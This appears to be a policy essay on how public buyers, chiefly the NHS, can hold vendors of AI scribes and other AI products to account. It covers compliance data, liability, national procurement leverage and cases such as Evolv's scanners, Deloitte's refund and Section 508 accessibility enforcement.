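Nobody has published compliance figures for scribes alone. The closest data come from *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025), which is based on freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. The requests covered two mandatory safety standards, one for the manufacturer and one for the organisation that uses the product. Among 9,292 uses of digital tools, 17.3% had documents for both standards and about 70% had none. Missing documents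 don't prove that a tool is dangerous, and the figures predate the June warning, but they suggest that a legal duty had little effect when no central body monitored compliance.

Local oversight also has gaps. When asked in April 2026 which GP practices used AI scribes, NHS Nottingham and Nottinghamshire ICB (2026), a regional health body, had no such list and suggested asking the practices. In August the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to NHS patients, opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), the investigators were concerned that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to reveal emerging risks. They expect to publish their findings in summer 2027.

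Patients have been finding errors themselves. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, described an AI scribe that dropped the word "null" from a test result, making the patient appear to have nerve damage. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 different scribes were in use.

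A practice would struggle to recover money for the Prozac error. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires clinicians to review and approve each output, so the vendor can argue that a doctor approved the note. If the practice had written its own template with a heading for medication advice, the vendor could also argue that the template prompted the model to fill that section. NHS England tells buyers that customising templates may affect who is liable. The trust or practice generally remains responsible to the patient, although it can sue the supplier.

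No supplier is publicly known to have paid a penalty over what its scribe wrote in an NHS record.

### What a national buyer could do

A national buyer could see patterns that a single trust would miss. Suppose a scribe invents a medicine in one note out of 20,000 (an illustrative rate). A trust that produces 10,000 notes a month should expect one such error every two months, and may well blame the doctor who signed the note. A buyer whose sites produce two million notes a month should expect 100. If staff report even a fifth of them, the buyer would have 20 examples to show the vendor within a month.

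A national buyer could also use that evidence to require the vendor, with one notice, to correct the fault at every site, and it could withhold part of a national fee instead of a practice's small subscription. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must set at least three performance indicators for most contracts above £5 million and publish the results at least once a year. A single practice's contract is far too small for that rule to apply. If one of the indicators were the rate of invented medicines, every hospital in the country could read the result. Under the Act, a serious breach can also justify excluding a supplier from later bids.

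The Midlands has already bought on a similar scale. HTN reports that the region's NHS organisation chose one scribe, Heidi, for all 1,239 GP practices and 15 trusts. The trusts that led the purchase prepared a safety case so that others "would not have to start from scratch", one of their managers said in Healthcare Management's *Heidi secures largest ever NHS ambient voice technology deal*.

But buying one product for everyone makes suspension harder. If the Midlands switched Heidi off over a dangerous fault, more than a thousand practices might have to type their own notes the next morning. A national buyer should keep at least two scribes under contract and regularly practise moving sites between them, so that the vendors believe it could leave.

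### Recorded cases

Few buyers have publicly used a formal remedy because of how an AI product behaved. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the terms of use, and Los Angeles switched off AllHere's chatbot as the company collapsed.

In 2022 the school district of Utica, New York, bought AI weapons scanners from Evolv for about $3.7 million. That October a student got a knife past them and stabbed another student. The district put metal detectors in the high school where it happened, but left Evolv's scanners in its other schools because it couldn't afford to replace them. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect. The settlement let some school customers cancel their contracts, which apparently had not given them that right.

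Australia's government recovered part of a fee of about A$440,000 in 2025, when the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to return the final instalment. An academic had found invented references in a report that Deloitte had partly produced with AI. The government was buying a report, not an AI product, but the case shows that a refund is much easier to claim when anyone can check the fault, in this case by looking up the references.

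In 2024, journalists reported that New York City's chatbot for businesses was advising them to break the law. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. Almost two years later, a new mayor announced plans to shut it down, partly to save money.

Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved. Each was tested on two simulated consultations, and all 20 showed some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) notes that Ontario's purchasing agency had relied on information from vendors without verifying it independently. Buyers that don't verify what vendors tell them will miss many breaches.

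Others probably settle quietly. A vendor would rather refund a few months' fees than have other customers hear about the fault, and a hospital may not want its patients to hear about it either. A buyer can also let a contract expire, which leaves no record of a dispute. In most cases, though, the most likely reason for the lack of a public dispute is that the contract never said how the product had to behave, so the vendor had not broken it.

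### Accessibility rules and vendors' own statements

American rules on accessible technology offer a much longer record of what happens when buyers rely on vendors' statements. Since 2001, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act has required federal agencies to buy and use technology that works for disabled people. For example, blind employees must be able to use an agency's software with a screen reader, which reads text aloud. Like a behavioural requirement, this rule concerns what the product does for its user, and a tester can check it by using the product.

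Vendors usually report their compliance on a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, where they state whether the product supports each criterion fully, partly or not at all. An accurate form can save an agency a great deal of work. In 2015 the librarian Laura DeLancey compared library database vendors' forms with tests of their databases and found that a substantial minority of the claims were wrong.

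In 2023, more than two decades after the standards took effect, the General Services Administration published an assessment of compliance across the government. Agencies scored an average of 1.79 out of 5 for conformance, and fewer than 30% of their most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully met the standards. Agencies make many of those pages and documents themselves, so vendors are not to blame for all of this. But agencies were also supposed to check the vendors' forms, and an agency that can't produce an accessible document may not notice that a product is inaccessible.

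Section 508 lets a disabled person file a complaint against the agency or sue it, but gives them no claim against the company that sold the product. The Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years, but it published no report between 2012 and 2023. A vendor that overstated its product's accessibility could reasonably expect that nobody would find out, and that if somebody did, the agency would only ask for a correction.

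In a California case, the vendors paid instead. Bryan Bashin, who is blind, could not properly use the state's campsite booking website. He sued the companies behind it under California's own False Claims Act, arguing that they had taken public money for a site that their contract required to be accessible. The companies settled in 2023 for $2 million. The contract gave Bashin a written standard, and he could show with an ordinary screen reader that the site failed it. A contract that sets a fixed test for a chatbot would give a member of the public similar evidence.
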